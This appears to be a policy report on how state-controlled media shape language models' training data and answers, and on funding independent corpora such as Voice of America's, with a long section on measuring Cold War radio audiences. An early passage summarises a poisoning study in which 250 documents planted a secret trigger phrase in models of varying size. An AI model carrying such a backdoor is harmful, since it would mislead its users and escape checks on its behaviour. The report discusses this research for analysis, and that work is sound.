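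| 18% | 333 | 73 |
| 12% | 1,000 | 136 |
| 6% | 3,000 | 191 |

A corpus would have to concentrate on particular topics to change a model's answers. Halving the state share across the whole Chinese part of CulturaX would take another 190 million documents. A few thousand articles could double the text available on a minor official or a local protest, but would add little to the amount on Xi Jinping.

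The state can add documents too. If a funder added 1,000 independent articles to the pool of 1,000 documents, cutting the state's share from 24% to 12%, the state could restore its share by adding about 316 documents. A government that distributes scripts to its newspapers or runs automated websites could produce those far more cheaply than independent journalists could write 1,000 articles.

Developers can give a small collection more weight by repeating it in the training data. Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, repeated text in smaller languages up to 2.5 times when training an open model for 34 European languages (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, *TildeOpen LLM*, 2026). At that rate, 400 independent documents would count as 1,000 in the calculation above. Developers could also place the documents late in training, when they might have more influence. A funder can recommend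 either step but can't require it.

All this assumes that the share of documents determines the effect, and the evidence for that is mixed. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports the experiment DFRLab cites, in which the effect depended on the number of malicious documents rather than their share. The same 250 documents compromised models of very different sizes to a similar degree, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

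But those documents taught the models to respond to a secret phrase, and the clean text contained no examples of a different response. Xi Jinping, by contrast, is described in conflicting ways across thousands of documents. The number of documents may therefore matter more for facts that appear nowhere else, while their share of the training text may matter more for the tone in which a model discusses a famous leader. The experiment with Llama 2 can't test this, because the number and share of scripted articles rose together.

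It is also unclear whether the share of state text or the share of frank writing matters. The other 760 documents in the example aren't all independent, and many may avoid criticism altogether. If only 50 of them are frank about the government, adding 50 more frank documents would double the amount of frank writing but lower the state share only from 24% to 23%. The added documents could matter a good deal if missing criticism causes the slant, but hardly at all if the volume of official text does.

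The mix also changes when independent publishers withdraw. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted pages from state-funded and public media in a large English web collection. Outlets under government control supplied 39% of those pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Most of the recent increase came from editorially independent broadcasters blocking crawlers, which cut their pages several-fold. These figures use each outlet's 2025 label for every year, but with 2022 labels the share still rises from 33% to 82%. Persuading such publishers to license their existing text might restore more text than a new corpus could add.

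Smaller languages need less independent text to change a model's answers. Li and colleagues found that state and public media supplied 17.8% of all Uyghur pages in a multilingual collection and 8.3% of Turkmen pages, compared with 0.2% of Chinese pages. These counts include public broadcasters from democracies and miss official text that other sites reprint, so they don't measure one government's influence. But they show how much a few outlets can contribute when a language has little else online.

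### Could developers fix this without a new corpus?

Developers could start by removing repeated passages as well as whole duplicate pages. Bergmanis and colleagues marked a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its five-word sequences had already appeared, which should catch some reused passages. Developers can also look for copies across releases of a web archive. This cut Li and colleagues' count of state media articles from 118 million to 58 million. State media's share of the corpus would fall by a smaller proportion, because the same process would also remove copies of other pages.

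Blocking known government and news sites would achieve little, since they supplied only 12% of the state-coordinated documents in CulturaX. If the same proportion held for the topic in the table, blocking those sites would lower the state share from 24% to about 22%, roughly the same effect as adding 100 independent documents.

Bergmanis and colleagues went further with Russian. They first blocked websites on lists of banned propaganda sources, including sites restricted by Latvia's media regulator, but still found anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western material. So they had a program sort the remaining documents into 200 topics and removed those with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

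Filtering on this scale is feasible, but the method removes text by subject, regardless of the writer's viewpoint. An exiled journalist's report on the war could be removed along with the propaganda. A model filtered this way might know less about the war. The five benchmarks used to compare TildeOpen with other models cover grammar, reading comprehension, general knowledge and reasoning, so they don't show whether its political answers improved. Independent articles could supply the missing information, and they would make up a larger share of the training text on the war if state text had been filtered out, so filtering and a new corpus could work well together.

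A better filter would target official wording wherever it appears. Waight and colleagues did this for research by comparing web pages with known state articles. Li and colleagues have openly released their collection, with a label for each outlet's degree of state control, so developers could use it for similar comparisons. A democracy that can't edit a company's training data could still pay to maintain such collections, probably for less than the cost of commissioning new writing.

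Developers could instead rely on what models learn from English. Llama 2 was trained on hardly any Chinese, yet it could answer in Chinese that China is an autocracy, presumably by drawing on English sources. This transfer is incomplete in commercial models, which are trained on a vast amount of English and still answer differently in Chinese. Waight and colleagues cite research showing that models are more consistent between languages that share vocabulary, so English may help least with languages that share little vocabulary with it. Developers can strengthen the connection between languages by training on translations, as Bergmanis and colleagues did with pairs of matching texts. But English sources may contain nothing about some local subjects, such as a Turkmen provincial governor.

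Post-training may be the cheapest way to reduce the influence of state media on a model's answers. In the Llama 2 experiment, Waight and colleagues used 6,706 instructions and answers, nearly all in English, to teach the models to respond. When they translated these into Chinese, changing only the language, scripted news had a smaller effect on the Chinese answers. They don't establish why, and some of the effect remained. A few thousand translated examples cost very little, and any developer could try them in Uyghur or Turkmen. This kind of post-training can change how a model uses what it has learned, but it can't supply facts that nobody has published.

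### Sources a chatbot finds through live search

A new corpus would have the least effect on the pages that a chatbot looks up while answering. In *AI-Amplified Narratives*, a study for FDD, Siskind (2026) and her team asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan in October and November 2025 and told them to cite their sources. In 57% of the responses, the chatbots cited at least one outlet that FDD considers state-aligned.

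Most of that result comes from Al Jazeera, which Qatar's government largely funds. The memo reports that the chatbots cited Al Jazeera 52% of the time. At an FDD event the next day, Siskind gave 52% as the figure for all state-aligned outlets, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Russian sources were less common. The Pravda network and the news agency TASS appeared in 20% of responses to neutral questions about Ukraine. For each neutral question, the test also included two loaded versions that ordinary users might not ask.

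Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, criticise earlier tests for using few questions and unclear methods. They generated questions automatically from documented Russian propaganda and news, and tested five models. The models repeated Kremlin arguments and cited propaganda outlets much less often than the earlier tests had suggested, especially when the questions resembled ordinary searches about Ukraine. This makes Russian propaganda in live search look like a smaller problem, though it doesn't contradict FDD's findings on Al Jazeera.

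Citations also seem to follow a different pattern from the effects of training data. In *FDD's Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), a transcript of that event, Joseph Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue describes a test of four chatbots in five languages. About one in five answers cited Russian state media, and the language of the question made no statistical difference. Language would probably matter if state text in the training data were responsible, but a search tool can find the same free article whatever language the user writes in.

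Better training wouldn't be enough for some of FDD's questions. One was what had happened in the Taiwan Strait that day, and no training corpus could contain the answer. The chatbot has to find a current page it is allowed to read. Siskind cites a survey by BuzzStream, a digital public relations firm, in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their articles to answer questions. For this problem, a government would do better to help independent outlets keep their current reporting open to search tools. This help is needed most on subjects that reliable outlets have neglected. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, calls these gaps data voids and describes how chatbots repeat false stories that have spread through fringe sites.

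More viewpoints would not guarantee more accurate answers. Li and colleagues asked four older models 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea, and gave them access to state media. When the researchers supplied only media from the country whose language the question was in, a model's answers differed more between languages. Pooling media from all the rival claimants made the answers more consistent, but the answers agreed less often with Wikipedia, the researchers' measure of accuracy. All the competing sources were state media, so the experiment doesn't show what effect independent reporting would have had.

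AI companies can change how their chatbots handle live search results without retraining the models. Like Siskind, Bodnar favours labelling state media and ranking it lower, based on a list that researchers update as new sites appear. Democracies that want such a list could find it awkward to decide what belongs on it. In 2025, State Media Monitor, the database that Li and colleagues used, reclassified the American agency behind Voice of America and Radio Free Asia as state-controlled. A chatbot that ranked all state-controlled outlets lower would demote those stations along with RT.

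## What independent text exists, and would developers use it?

An open corpus of independent news already exists in several contested languages. *Multilingual Open Text Release 1* (2022) describes 2.8 million news articles in 44 languages, dating from 2001 to 2022, all from Voice of America (VOA) websites. Palen-Michel, Kim and Lignos, at Brandeis University, built the corpus to provide more text for languages with few digital resources. They were not trying to counter state media, but the corpus is close to what a democracy might fund.

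### A corpus made from Voice of America

The team listed VOA's 51 news sites and used the sitemaps to find every page. To check that the sitemaps were complete, they searched the Internet Archive, which turned up only five extra Thai articles and three French ones. A program then extracted the text and dropped clutter such as login prompts and readers' comments. The team repeated the process about once a month to pick up new articles.

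VOA also carries stories from the Associated Press, Reuters and Agence France-Presse. These are not free to reuse, so the team removed them automatically. The team used a language detector to delete English paragraphs from pages in other languages. The detector could not recognise Tibetan, so for those pages the team relied on the language of the website.

The licensing was simple because VOA's staff are federal employees, and American law puts their work in the public domain. The team released the collection under a licence that requires only attribution. They regard VOA as independent because a 1994 law bars officials from interfering in its reporting, though there has since been a legal fight over its independence.

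The table gives the corpus's contents for ten languages whose speakers mostly live with a state-controlled press.

| Language | News articles | Captions and short descriptions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mandarin Chinese | 297,587 | 55,306 |
| Vietnamese | 153,287 | 29,079 |
| Persian | 140,724 | 1 |
| Russian | 104,817 | 13,594 |
| Burmese | 53,456 | 28,316 |
| Lao | 31,619 | 4,692 |
| Tibetan | 14,715 | 30,687 |
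| Arabic | 0 | 0 |
| Turkmen | 0 | 0 |
| Uyghur | 0 | 0 |

Two-thirds of the Tibetan items in the VOA corpus are captions, mostly for audio, and contain little text. Uyghur and Turkmen are missing because other American-funded stations cover them. But VOA could supply a large share of the available text in the small languages it published in. The corpus has about ten times as much Lao text as Wikipedia had when the team compared them.

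The Chinese part of CulturaX alone contains 3.1 million documents that matched state-coordinated media, more than the VOA articles in all 44 languages combined. The two counts are not strictly comparable. The CulturaX figure counts web pages, so an article reprinted on ten sites counts ten times, and a page can match by sharing only a few passages with a state article. Multilingual Open Text counts each article once, on VOA's own site, and excludes copies elsewhere.

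A fairer comparison counts original articles from both sources. Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX for text from about 730,000 state-coordinated articles, roughly two and a half times the number of VOA articles in Mandarin. This still favours VOA, because the 730,000 were only a sample of what Chinese state media had published.

Some of the VOA text would also be familiar to developers, since the pages were free to read and web archives probably hold many of them. The corpus adds clean text, clear rights, and, for many articles, a date and keywords. Developers could use the keywords to give more weight to articles on a particular subject.

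### What else a funder could include

Radio Free Asia (RFA) has reported in Uyghur and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty in Turkmen. Unlike VOA's work, theirs does not enter the public domain automatically, because both stations are private non-profit companies whose journalists are not federal employees. A corpus builder would ordinarily need each station's permission, but Congress funds both through grants and could make an open licence a condition of the money. The BBC likewise owns what its Russian, Persian, Arabic and Chinese services produce, although the public pays for it.

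Exile media own the rights to their work, so a funder would have to negotiate with dozens of small publishers. Video may be easier to license. YouTube lets people upload videos under a Creative Commons licence, which allows anyone to reuse them, and Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) collected transcripts of more than two million such videos for *Common Corpus*. Exiled journalists who work mainly on YouTube could contribute by changing a setting, if they were willing to allow that reuse.

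A funder could also search the web for pages that already carry an open licence. Several projects have tried this and found it hard to tell what a licence covers. Langlais and colleagues point out that a Creative Commons logo on a blog may apply to one photograph and not the article beside it.

Wikipedia's text is openly licensed, but anyone who adapts it must share the result on the same terms. Developers already use it heavily, so repackaging it would achieve little. Helping volunteers write more articles in small languages might achieve more.

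Digitised books are free to use once their copyright expires, usually 70 years after the author's death. When Langlais and colleagues could not identify an author, they generally kept only works from before 1884. Old books can teach a model vocabulary and style, but they contain nothing about current leaders.

One planned dataset would cover more recent politics. The International Press Institute, a network of journalists that defends press freedom, holds thousands of reports, case files and recordings about censorship from 1950 to 2005. They exist only in analogue form. The Open Knowledge Foundation, which promotes open data, wants to help turn them into an open dataset for AI, with a charter that would set the licence terms. When it announced the project, it was still developing the idea and seeking funding. The dataset could give models detailed accounts of how governments silenced newspapers,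 a subject that those governments' own media avoid, but its coverage would end in 2005, seven years before Xi Jinping came to power.

### Two trillion tokens, but little Chinese

Common Corpus, which France's culture ministry supported, is far larger than the VOA corpus. It has about 2 trillion tokens in 517 million documents, and more than half of the text is in the public domain. Very little of the corpus is in contested languages. Langlais and colleagues count 9.4 billion tokens of Russian, 2.7 billion of Arabic and 2.2 billion of Chinese, together less than 1% of the total. Uyghur, Tibetan and Turkmen are not among the corpus's 50 largest languages, so it has fewer than 349 million tokens of each.

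Common Corpus contains about twice as much Estonian as Chinese, although only about a million people speak Estonian. This is probably because the European Union publishes its laws in Estonian and lets people reuse them. The corpus consists largely of such official documents, along with scientific papers, computer code, and old books and newspapers. It has little recent journalism, apart from any in the YouTube transcripts. Some of the Chinese text comes from the United Nations, whose documents are written mostly by officials and diplomats.

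Taiwan's public corpus has the same weakness. A funder who aimed for as many tokens as possible would probably get mostly official and very old texts, because recent political reporting usually belongs to someone who earns a living from it.

Open collections can still give developers text they lack. Langlais and colleagues compared their corpus with the 1,000 largest sites in FineWeb, a popular dataset of web pages, and found that less than 2% of the pages overlapped. They had gathered many large PDF files, which web crawlers often miss.

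### When the reporting stops

A corpus can preserve articles after their publisher closes, but it can't supply new ones. On 15 March 2025 the US Agency for Global Media, which distributes the money Congress approves for Radio Free Asia (RFA), ended the station's grant. Within three weeks RFA's shortwave broadcasts in Mandarin, Tibetan and Lao had stopped, according to its article *RFA radio transmissions to China, Tibet halted* (2025). In *RFA announces mass layoffs, shutdown of major language services* (2025), the station said that its Uyghur, Tibetan, Burmese and Lao services would publish nothing new after May. It described its Uyghur service as the only independent Uyghur news service in the world. That October RFA suspended all news operations, and DW reported that this was the station's first complete halt in almost 30 years.

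Meanwhile, Chinese state radio was expanding in the same languages. China National Radio listed one Tibetan programme on the international shortwave schedule for summer 2024 and 17 for winter 2025–26 (Bongiovanni, *China boosts radio coverage in Tibet and Xinjiang as US-backed voices fade*). The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Silencing RFA Uyghur Echoes Past Mistakes* counts 16 new Chinese state frequencies for Uyghur since March 2025.

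These figures need some caution because broadcasters report their own plans for the schedule, and some register more frequencies than they use. Bongiovanni thinks a direct link with the American cuts is hard to verify. Sixteen of the 17 Tibetan programmes were already on the summer 2025 schedule, which began only about two weeks after RFA lost its grant, so China may have planned some of them before the grant ended. Radio also becomes training text only if someone transcribes it. But the state was clearly investing in these languages while the main independent supplier was laying off its staff.

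RFA has since partly recovered. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that the station resumed broadcasting to China in Mandarin, Tibetan and Uyghur in February 2026. It hired private companies to transmit its programmes, and its Mandarin programmes were at first available only online, according to The Standard's *Radio Free Asia says it resumes broadcast to China*.

In September, Radio Free Asia (2026) reported that its language teams were still working on contract and that it still had no access to the government's transmitters. It is rebuilding its Korean and Mandarin desks before its other language desks. In November, campaigners were still asking for full restoration of Tibetan services at RFA and VOA, according to Tibetan Review's *Full restoration, strengthening urged for US-funded Tibetan broadcast services* (2026).

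RFA's new output is also less useful for a corpus because its teams have concentrated on podcasts, short videos and social media, though they still publish some written stories. Someone would have to transcribe the recordings, and speech recognition is likely to be less accurate in Tibetan or Uyghur than in languages with more data.

Even a well-funded newsroom adds text slowly. When Palen-Michel and colleagues returned to VOA's sites after about a month, they typically found between a few hundred and 2,000 new pages in each language other than English. At 2,000 pages a month, matching the number of Mandarin articles already in the corpus would take about 12 years. A funder who wants a large collection soon will therefore depend mainly on archives, and can use new reporting to fill particular gaps.

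### Estonia offers its corpus to Meta

Developers may not want a national corpus even when it is free. The University of Tartu began collecting Estonian text in 1998, and the Institute of the Estonian Language, a state body, now manages the work. The corpus grew from less than 0.6 billion words in 2013 to 3.8 billion in 2023, according to the Institute of Central Europe. In 2020 the Estonian state began trying to persuade large AI developers to use it, but "so far, without success," according to the institute's director, Arvi Tavast, quoted in Eesti Elu's *Language Sovereignty in an Age of Technological Colonialism*.

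In early 2025 Estonia's justice ministry announced that Meta would get access to almost 4 billion words. ERR News' *Estonia gives Meta access to 4 billion words* reports that by that evening the ministry had changed the headline of its press release to say only that Meta was interested. The ministry also told a newspaper that it had no separate deal with the company.

Ministers disagreed publicly about the idea. Prime Minister Kristen Michal said the material should not go to the first company that asked. The culture minister, Heidy Purga, wanted agreements on copyright and licensing, and complained that Meta does business in Estonia without paying taxes there. ERR News' *Ministers rule out giving Estonian content to AI companies for free* also quotes the education minister, Kristina Kallas, who was in favour. She planned to bring AI into schools and worried about how well it would handle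 Estonian. News Media Europe, which represents publishers, asked the justice ministry to reconsider, or at least to wait until it had agreed terms with the rights holders.

The publishers had good reason to be interested, since about 60% of the corpus comes from the media, according to an interview with Tavast reported in ERR News' *EKI*. Tavast thought Estonia had more to gain than Meta, whose AI budget for the year was $60 billion, almost three times Estonia's national budget. He thought the big developers had probably already processed more Estonian text than the corpus contained.

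If he is right, the companies' lack of interest is understandable, because the corpus would give them clearer rights and tidier text but few new facts about Estonia. Companies would probably respond the same way to a Chinese or Russian corpus assembled from public websites. A Uyghur or Turkmen corpus could offer developers much more new material, but they have few customers in these languages to justify the effort.

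When an interviewer also asked about DeepSeek, the justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, said she would meet its representatives, but that Estonia views countries with different values differently. A government can make that distinction when it negotiates with each company, but not after it publishes a corpus under an open licence.

The institute has continued to expand the collection. In a November 2025 presentation, Aedmaa and Uiboaed's *Advancing Language Resources*, it reported 8.03 billion words towards a target of 15 billion. It listed Meta and the French company Mistral AI as partners but did not describe what either had done with the text. Nisu and Vare's *The Digital Rescue Operation of the Estonian Language* (2026) reports that uncertainty over copyright and data protection still often hinders the use of Estonian language data. ERR News' *Ministry mulling amendment to give AI access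 to public data in Estonian* describes a plan to state explicitly in law that AI developers may use public language data.

### Who has used open text

Large companies sometimes seek out data they lack. The Common European Language Data Space (2025), a European Union project, reports that big American technology companies licensed many of the language datasets built by European research organisations, for use in services such as machine translation. These datasets were typically small and of high quality, and commercial users often had to pay for them, so a high price or a small size need not deter developers.

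Many of the first users of Multilingual Open Text belonged to Masakhane, a community of researchers who work on African languages. One user wanted to translate news about Mozambique from Portuguese into Emakhuwa, a language spoken there. Projects like this show that people will use a free news corpus, but such projects have little to do with how a chatbot answers political questions.

Langlais and colleagues name two language models trained on Common Corpus, both from their own company, Pleias. The models have only 350 million and 1.2 billion weights, and they performed about as well as others of similar size on tests of grammar and everyday reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that the corpus's 2 trillion tokens are enough only for small models, since recent large ones trained on 14 to 36 trillion. A bigger developer could still add the corpus to its other data, and large companies may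 already use more open text than anyone can document.

Small teams are the most likely users, because they can't afford to clean web text themselves. The makers of Academia Sinica's chatbot, for example, might have used a free Taiwanese dataset if a suitable one had existed.

A corpus can also reach developers indirectly, as the articles from China's party education app did. A funder could offer independent text to the people who maintain popular datasets, which might work better than approaching Meta or OpenAI.

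### What it costs

Building a dataset is cheap when the text already exists and the rights are clear. Palen-Michel, Kim and Lignos credit a single research grant from their university for *Multilingual Open Text*. The compressed files on the project's download page total 5.6 gigabytes, small enough to fit on an ordinary phone.

Producing journalism costs far more than compiling it into a corpus. Bongiovanni puts RFA's funding at $71 million in 2024, out of more than $800 million for its parent agency. Congress approved $653 million for the agency for 2026, according to the Uyghur Times. These sums also pay for broadcasting, so they aren't the price of a corpus. But Multilingual Open Text was cheap only because American taxpayers had already paid for two decades of reporting.

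Licensing existing work from exile media would probably fall between the two. The price would depend on what the publishers thought they were giving up. A small outlet that gives its articles away and relies on donations might accept a modest fee, which could help keep it running. A newspaper that sells subscriptions, or hopes to sell its archive to an AI company, would have reason to ask for much more, since an open licence would let every developer use the archive for free.

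## How many people listened to foreign broadcasts, and how do we know?

Radio Liberty's own research unit estimated that about a quarter of Soviet adults listened to Western radio in an average week in the 1980s. The unit could not survey anyone inside the Soviet Union. R. Eugene Parta, who joined the unit in 1969 and directed it from 1981, explains in *Discovering the Hidden Listener* (2007) that the authorities would have treated such research as close to espionage. A corpus funder would face a similar problem in measuring use, since AI companies rarely say what they train on.

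### Interviews with travellers

At first Radio Liberty relied on listeners' letters and chance meetings. At the Brussels World Fair in 1958, its interviewers spoke to more than 300 Soviet citizens, 65 of whom listened to the station. From 1970, as more Soviet citizens travelled to the West, its research unit hired independent research institutes to interview them systematically. By 1990 the unit had more than 50,000 interviews.

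Few travellers would have agreed to an open survey. They usually moved in supervised groups, and there was evidence that officials had briefed many of them on dealing with foreigners. Interviewers therefore steered an ordinary conversation towards radio and television and filled in the questionnaire afterwards. Parta reports that they asked about Western stations in general and did not know that any one station had a special interest. By the mid-1980s travellers were less afraid, and interviewers could use the questionnaire openly. An institute in Vienna printed its questions on the backs of postcards.

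The unit also compared results from different cities and discarded data that did not fit the rest. This could expose a careless interviewer, but not a mistake that all the interviewers shared.

### From travellers to the whole population

Travellers were more likely than other Soviet citizens to be male, urban, educated and middle-aged. About a quarter belonged to the Communist Party, compared with 9% of adults. To correct for such differences, the unit used a computer simulation that the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and his team had developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

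The simulation began with a model of the Soviet population. The team divided adults by age (three groups), education (two levels), sex, and urban or rural residence, which made 24 cells. Adding ten regions made 240, and adding party membership made 480, according to Parta. The census did not publish figures for such detailed combinations, so the team estimated them from broader totals.

The program used a method now known as iterative proportional fitting. The numbers below follow a worked example from Parta's *Under the Radar* (2022), with labels added for illustration. Suppose half of all adults live in rural areas and 40% have a secondary education. If the two were unrelated, 20% of adults would fall into both groups. The researchers think the true share is lower, so they start with 10%. The four cells in the table of residence by education now add up to only 90%. The program scales the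 rows to match their known totals, then the columns, and repeats this until both fit.

| Group | Starting guess | Final estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Country, secondary education | 10% | 16% |
| Country, less education | 30% | 34% |
| Town, secondary education | 20% | 24% |
| Town, less education | 30% | 26% |

The final estimates match all the known totals but still depend on the researchers' guess. If they had started with 20% in the first cell, that cell would have stayed at 20%.

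The simulation then estimated the share of people in each cell who listened. Some cells contained very few interviews, especially those for less educated people in the smaller regions. For these cells, the simulation took the listening rate of educated people in the same region and adjusted it by the difference between the two groups in the whole database. If 30% of educated people in a region listened, and less educated people were generally half as likely to listen, the estimate would be 15%. This assumes that education makes a similar difference in every region. Finally, the simulation multiplied each cell's listening rate by its population and added up the results.

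Ordinary margins of error did not apply, because the travellers were not a random sample. The team instead calculated how much an estimate would change if it had put one respondent in the wrong category. The data were weak for older, less educated rural women, who were numerous in the population but few among the travellers. From 1986 the unit also tracked a "core audience" of educated urban adults, for whom it had the best data. They listened at about twice the national rate.

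Weighting could not correct for political screening. The state let people travel only if it considered them loyal, so a loyal 40-year-old engineer had to represent engineers of the same age whom the state would never have allowed to leave.

### Weekly reach by station

Weekly reach is the share of adults who listened to a station at least once in a week. The table gives the estimates in Parta's chapter on listening trends. Many people listened to more than one station, so the figures can't be added together.

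| Station | 1973–74 | 1979–80 | Later in the 1980s |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Voice of America | 19% | 15% | About 15% until 1989 |
| BBC | 11% | 8% | Between 5% and 10% |
| Radio Liberty | 9% | 7% | 10% in 1985, 17% in late 1989 |
| Deutsche Welle (West Germany) | 5% | 5% | About 5% until 1986, then falling to 2% by 1990 |

An earlier estimate put Voice of America's audience at 23% in 1970–72, but it was based on only about 2,000 interviews, and Parta treats it as a rough approximation. By 1989–90, Western stations together reached more than 50 million people a week.

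The audience also depended on what Soviet media offered. Between 1985 and 1986 the combined weekly reach fell from 25.6% to 18.9% as censorship loosened and the Soviet press became livelier. Reach recovered after the authorities stopped interfering with the broadcasts.

### Jamming

The Soviet Union jammed foreign stations, transmitting on their frequencies to try to drown them out. It jammed Radio Liberty continuously from the station's first day on air in March 1953 until November 1988. It jammed Voice of America and the BBC on and off from 1948 to 1987, as East-West relations changed. At the height of the Cold War, jamming cost considerably more than the broadcasts.

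Parta describes people who got around jamming by listening at country houses, where it was weaker, or by modifying their radios to receive extra short-wave bands.

About half the listeners in one of the unit's studies said they tuned in less often and for shorter periods after jamming of the other major stations resumed in the early 1980s. Yet by 1984 weekly reach was back at its 1980 level. Weekly reach counts each person once, however little they listen, so it missed much of the decline in listening.

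After jamming of Radio Liberty ended, its weekly reach rose from 10% in 1988 to 16.8% in the second half of 1989. The largest increases were in Moscow and Leningrad, where jamming had been heaviest. Most of the station's gain came from the audiences of other Western broadcasters, and the total audience for Western radio grew only slightly. But the average listener tuned in more often, about 3.4 times a week in 1989 compared with 2.2 in 1980.

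### Who listened, and why

Radio Liberty's audience was mostly male, urban and educated. In 1989 it reached 28% of men each week but only 8% of women, according to Parta. Listening was highest in Moscow and Leningrad and lower in Central Asia. The station broadcast in Turkmen and other Central Asian languages, but in every non-Russian region studied, more people listened in Russian. The Russian service was on the air all day and the smaller services had far fewer hours, so this may not reflect a preference for Russian.

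Listening also varied with political views. The unit used five questions about civil liberties to sort urban adults into groups from "liberal" to "hardline". About one in eight counted as liberal, and almost 80% of this group listened to Western radio. Liberals made up half of Radio Liberty's audience. Hardliners were about as numerous but seldom listened. Party membership made little difference to whether people listened.

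In 1985, 77% of listeners said they wanted the latest news, 70% wanted information they couldn't get at home, and 39% used the broadcasts to check what Soviet media had told them. Only 20% mentioned entertainment, but a Soviet survey from a few years earlier put the figure at about 69%. Parta thinks the travellers Radio Liberty surveyed included too few of the young people who tuned in for music, which would have made its audience look more serious and political than it was.

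Listeners also rated the BBC as more credible than the two American stations in 1987. Its credibility score, positive ratings minus negative ones, was 56, compared with 38 for Radio Liberty and 33 for Voice of America. Parta suggests that the American stations' more political broadcasts may have lowered their scores.

### Comparing the estimates with surveys inside the country

Soviet sociologists had been studying the same audience. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the Institute of Sociology questioned 6,365 people in six cities, and 27% said they listened to Western radio every week. Elena Bashkirova, a former researcher at the institute, presented the results in 2004. Parta finds them very close to Radio Liberty's estimates of 20% to 26% for those years.

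The two figures don't match as closely as they appear to. The Soviet survey covered only cities, while Radio Liberty's estimates also included rural areas, where fewer people listened. Its estimate for cities alone would have been higher, perhaps well above 27%. On the other hand, some people may have been reluctant to tell a Soviet interviewer that they listened to foreign radio. Both surveys still indicate a large audience.

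More comparisons became possible around 1990, and Parta collects several of them. The dates, places and questions did not always match.

| Comparison | Any Western station: local surveys | Any Western station: travellers | Radio Liberty or Radio Free Europe: local surveys | Radio Liberty or Radio Free Europe: travellers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Past year, 1990 | 30–33% | 29% | 13–14% | 19% |
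| Baltic states, weekly, 1989–90 | 30% | 29% | 14% | 19% |
| Leningrad, 1989 and 1991 | – | – | 20% | 24% |
| Students in Vilnius | 50% | 52% | 28% | 29% |

The estimates for Western radio as a whole agree well. But in all four comparisons, the unit's figure for its own stations is higher than the local figure, sometimes by about a third or more. Soviet media had long attacked Radio Liberty, so people may have hidden their listening from local interviewers, as Parta suggests. The travellers may also have been unusually interested in politics. Whatever the reason, the evidence for a large total audience is stronger than the evidence for Radio Liberty's share of it.

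Surveys in Russia in the early 1990s also asked whether people had ever listened to particular Western stations. Parta concludes from the answers that 30% to 40% of adults, or perhaps more, had done so during the Cold War. For Eastern Europe, *Under the Radar* puts the figure at about half of all adults. It cites *Cold War Broadcasting* (2010), which Parta edited with A. Ross Johnson and which includes once-secret documents from the countries concerned. East European travellers were easier to interview abroad than Soviet travellers and more representative of their populations.

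### Fear, drink and an interest in high numbers

*Under the Radar* includes an account by a Soviet emigrant who interviewed travellers in Copenhagen. He posed as a businessman, a writer or a sailor who had defected, and he carried whiskey because people talked more freely when they drank. One Communist Party member, drunk in a Chinese restaurant, admitted that he listened to many Western stations, and after the questions were over he asked what would happen to him.

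Fear probably led some travellers to deny listening, which would make the estimates too low. But a friendly emigrant who brought up foreign radio over a drink might have encouraged others to exaggerate. The Copenhagen interviewer expected from the start to find listeners. For a time, the unit also paid less for interviews with people who did not listen, on the grounds that these were shorter, which gave interviewers a financial reason to find listeners. The unit later made the payments equal, partly to avoid distorting the survey.

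The stations needed large audiences. Parta writes that Radio Liberty survived several attacks from American officials and members of Congress because his unit could show that many people listened. Other broadcasters used the same data to defend their budgets. This doesn't mean that anyone falsified the results, and sharing them with rival stations made it harder to favour one. But Parta is defending research that he directed, and some details differ between his two books. For example, the unit interviewed Soviet emigrants for a separate project, which it did not use to estimate the size of the audience. Parta puts the number of interviews at more than 25,000 in the first book and more than 15,000 in the second.

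### The BBC's audience in 2026

Broadcasters still measure their audiences by weekly reach. In July 2026 the BBC reported an international audience of 502 million people a week, up 11% in a year (Advanced Television, *BBC grows global audience to over half a billion*, 2026). The World Service accounted for 355 million. The BBC said 76% of the World Service's reach was in countries with low press freedom, which would be about 270 million people. Its Persian service reached nearly 25 million.

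These numbers include many people who get their news through social media. The World Service's digital audience grew by more than 40% in the year, and the BBC credited TikTok and Instagram with most of the growth in its Brazilian and Spanish-language services. Someone who sees one short video in a week can count the same as someone who reads the news every day. A social media platform may also show a BBC video to someone who never looked for it, whereas a Soviet listener had to find the station through the noise. A broadcaster that moves to video can gain viewers while publishing less text that a corpus could include.

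The BBC has also tried to measure its influence on what people discuss. Its *Global Signals* study examined social media in Russian and Arabic from February to May 2026 (Linden, 2026, *BBC World Service launches research into global disinformation*). Researchers collected more than 100,000 posts from known disinformation accounts and over 54,000 that mentioned the BBC. Arabic-speaking users regularly mentioned the BBC when discussing its journalism. Russia blocks the BBC, so people there often have to get around the restrictions to read it.

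Post counts don't measure how many people are involved, and some posts mention the BBC only to attack it. The researchers found networks in both languages that created fake BBC personas and content. A web crawler could collect these forgeries along with real reports. Taking articles directly from the publisher and recording their origin would avoid that problem.

### What weekly reach leaves out

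Weekly reach doesn't show whether people understood or believed what they heard. It also leaves out people who only heard about a broadcast from a friend. Soviet liberals, who listened most, were also the most likely to get news by word of mouth, so the broadcasts probably reached some people who never tuned in.

Reach also does not show that a broadcast changed anyone's mind. Parta acknowledges that, before the reforms of the late 1980s, the stations may have done little more than reinforce the views of people who were already critical. Separating persuasion from reinforcement requires comparing similar people with and without access to a station.

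### Measuring the reach of a corpus

Weekly reach has no direct equivalent for a training corpus, because people don't listen to or read the corpus itself. If a large company trained a model on a few articles from the corpus, a funder could claim every user of that company's chatbot as its audience. It would be more informative to check which documents were used in training and how they affected the answers people receive.

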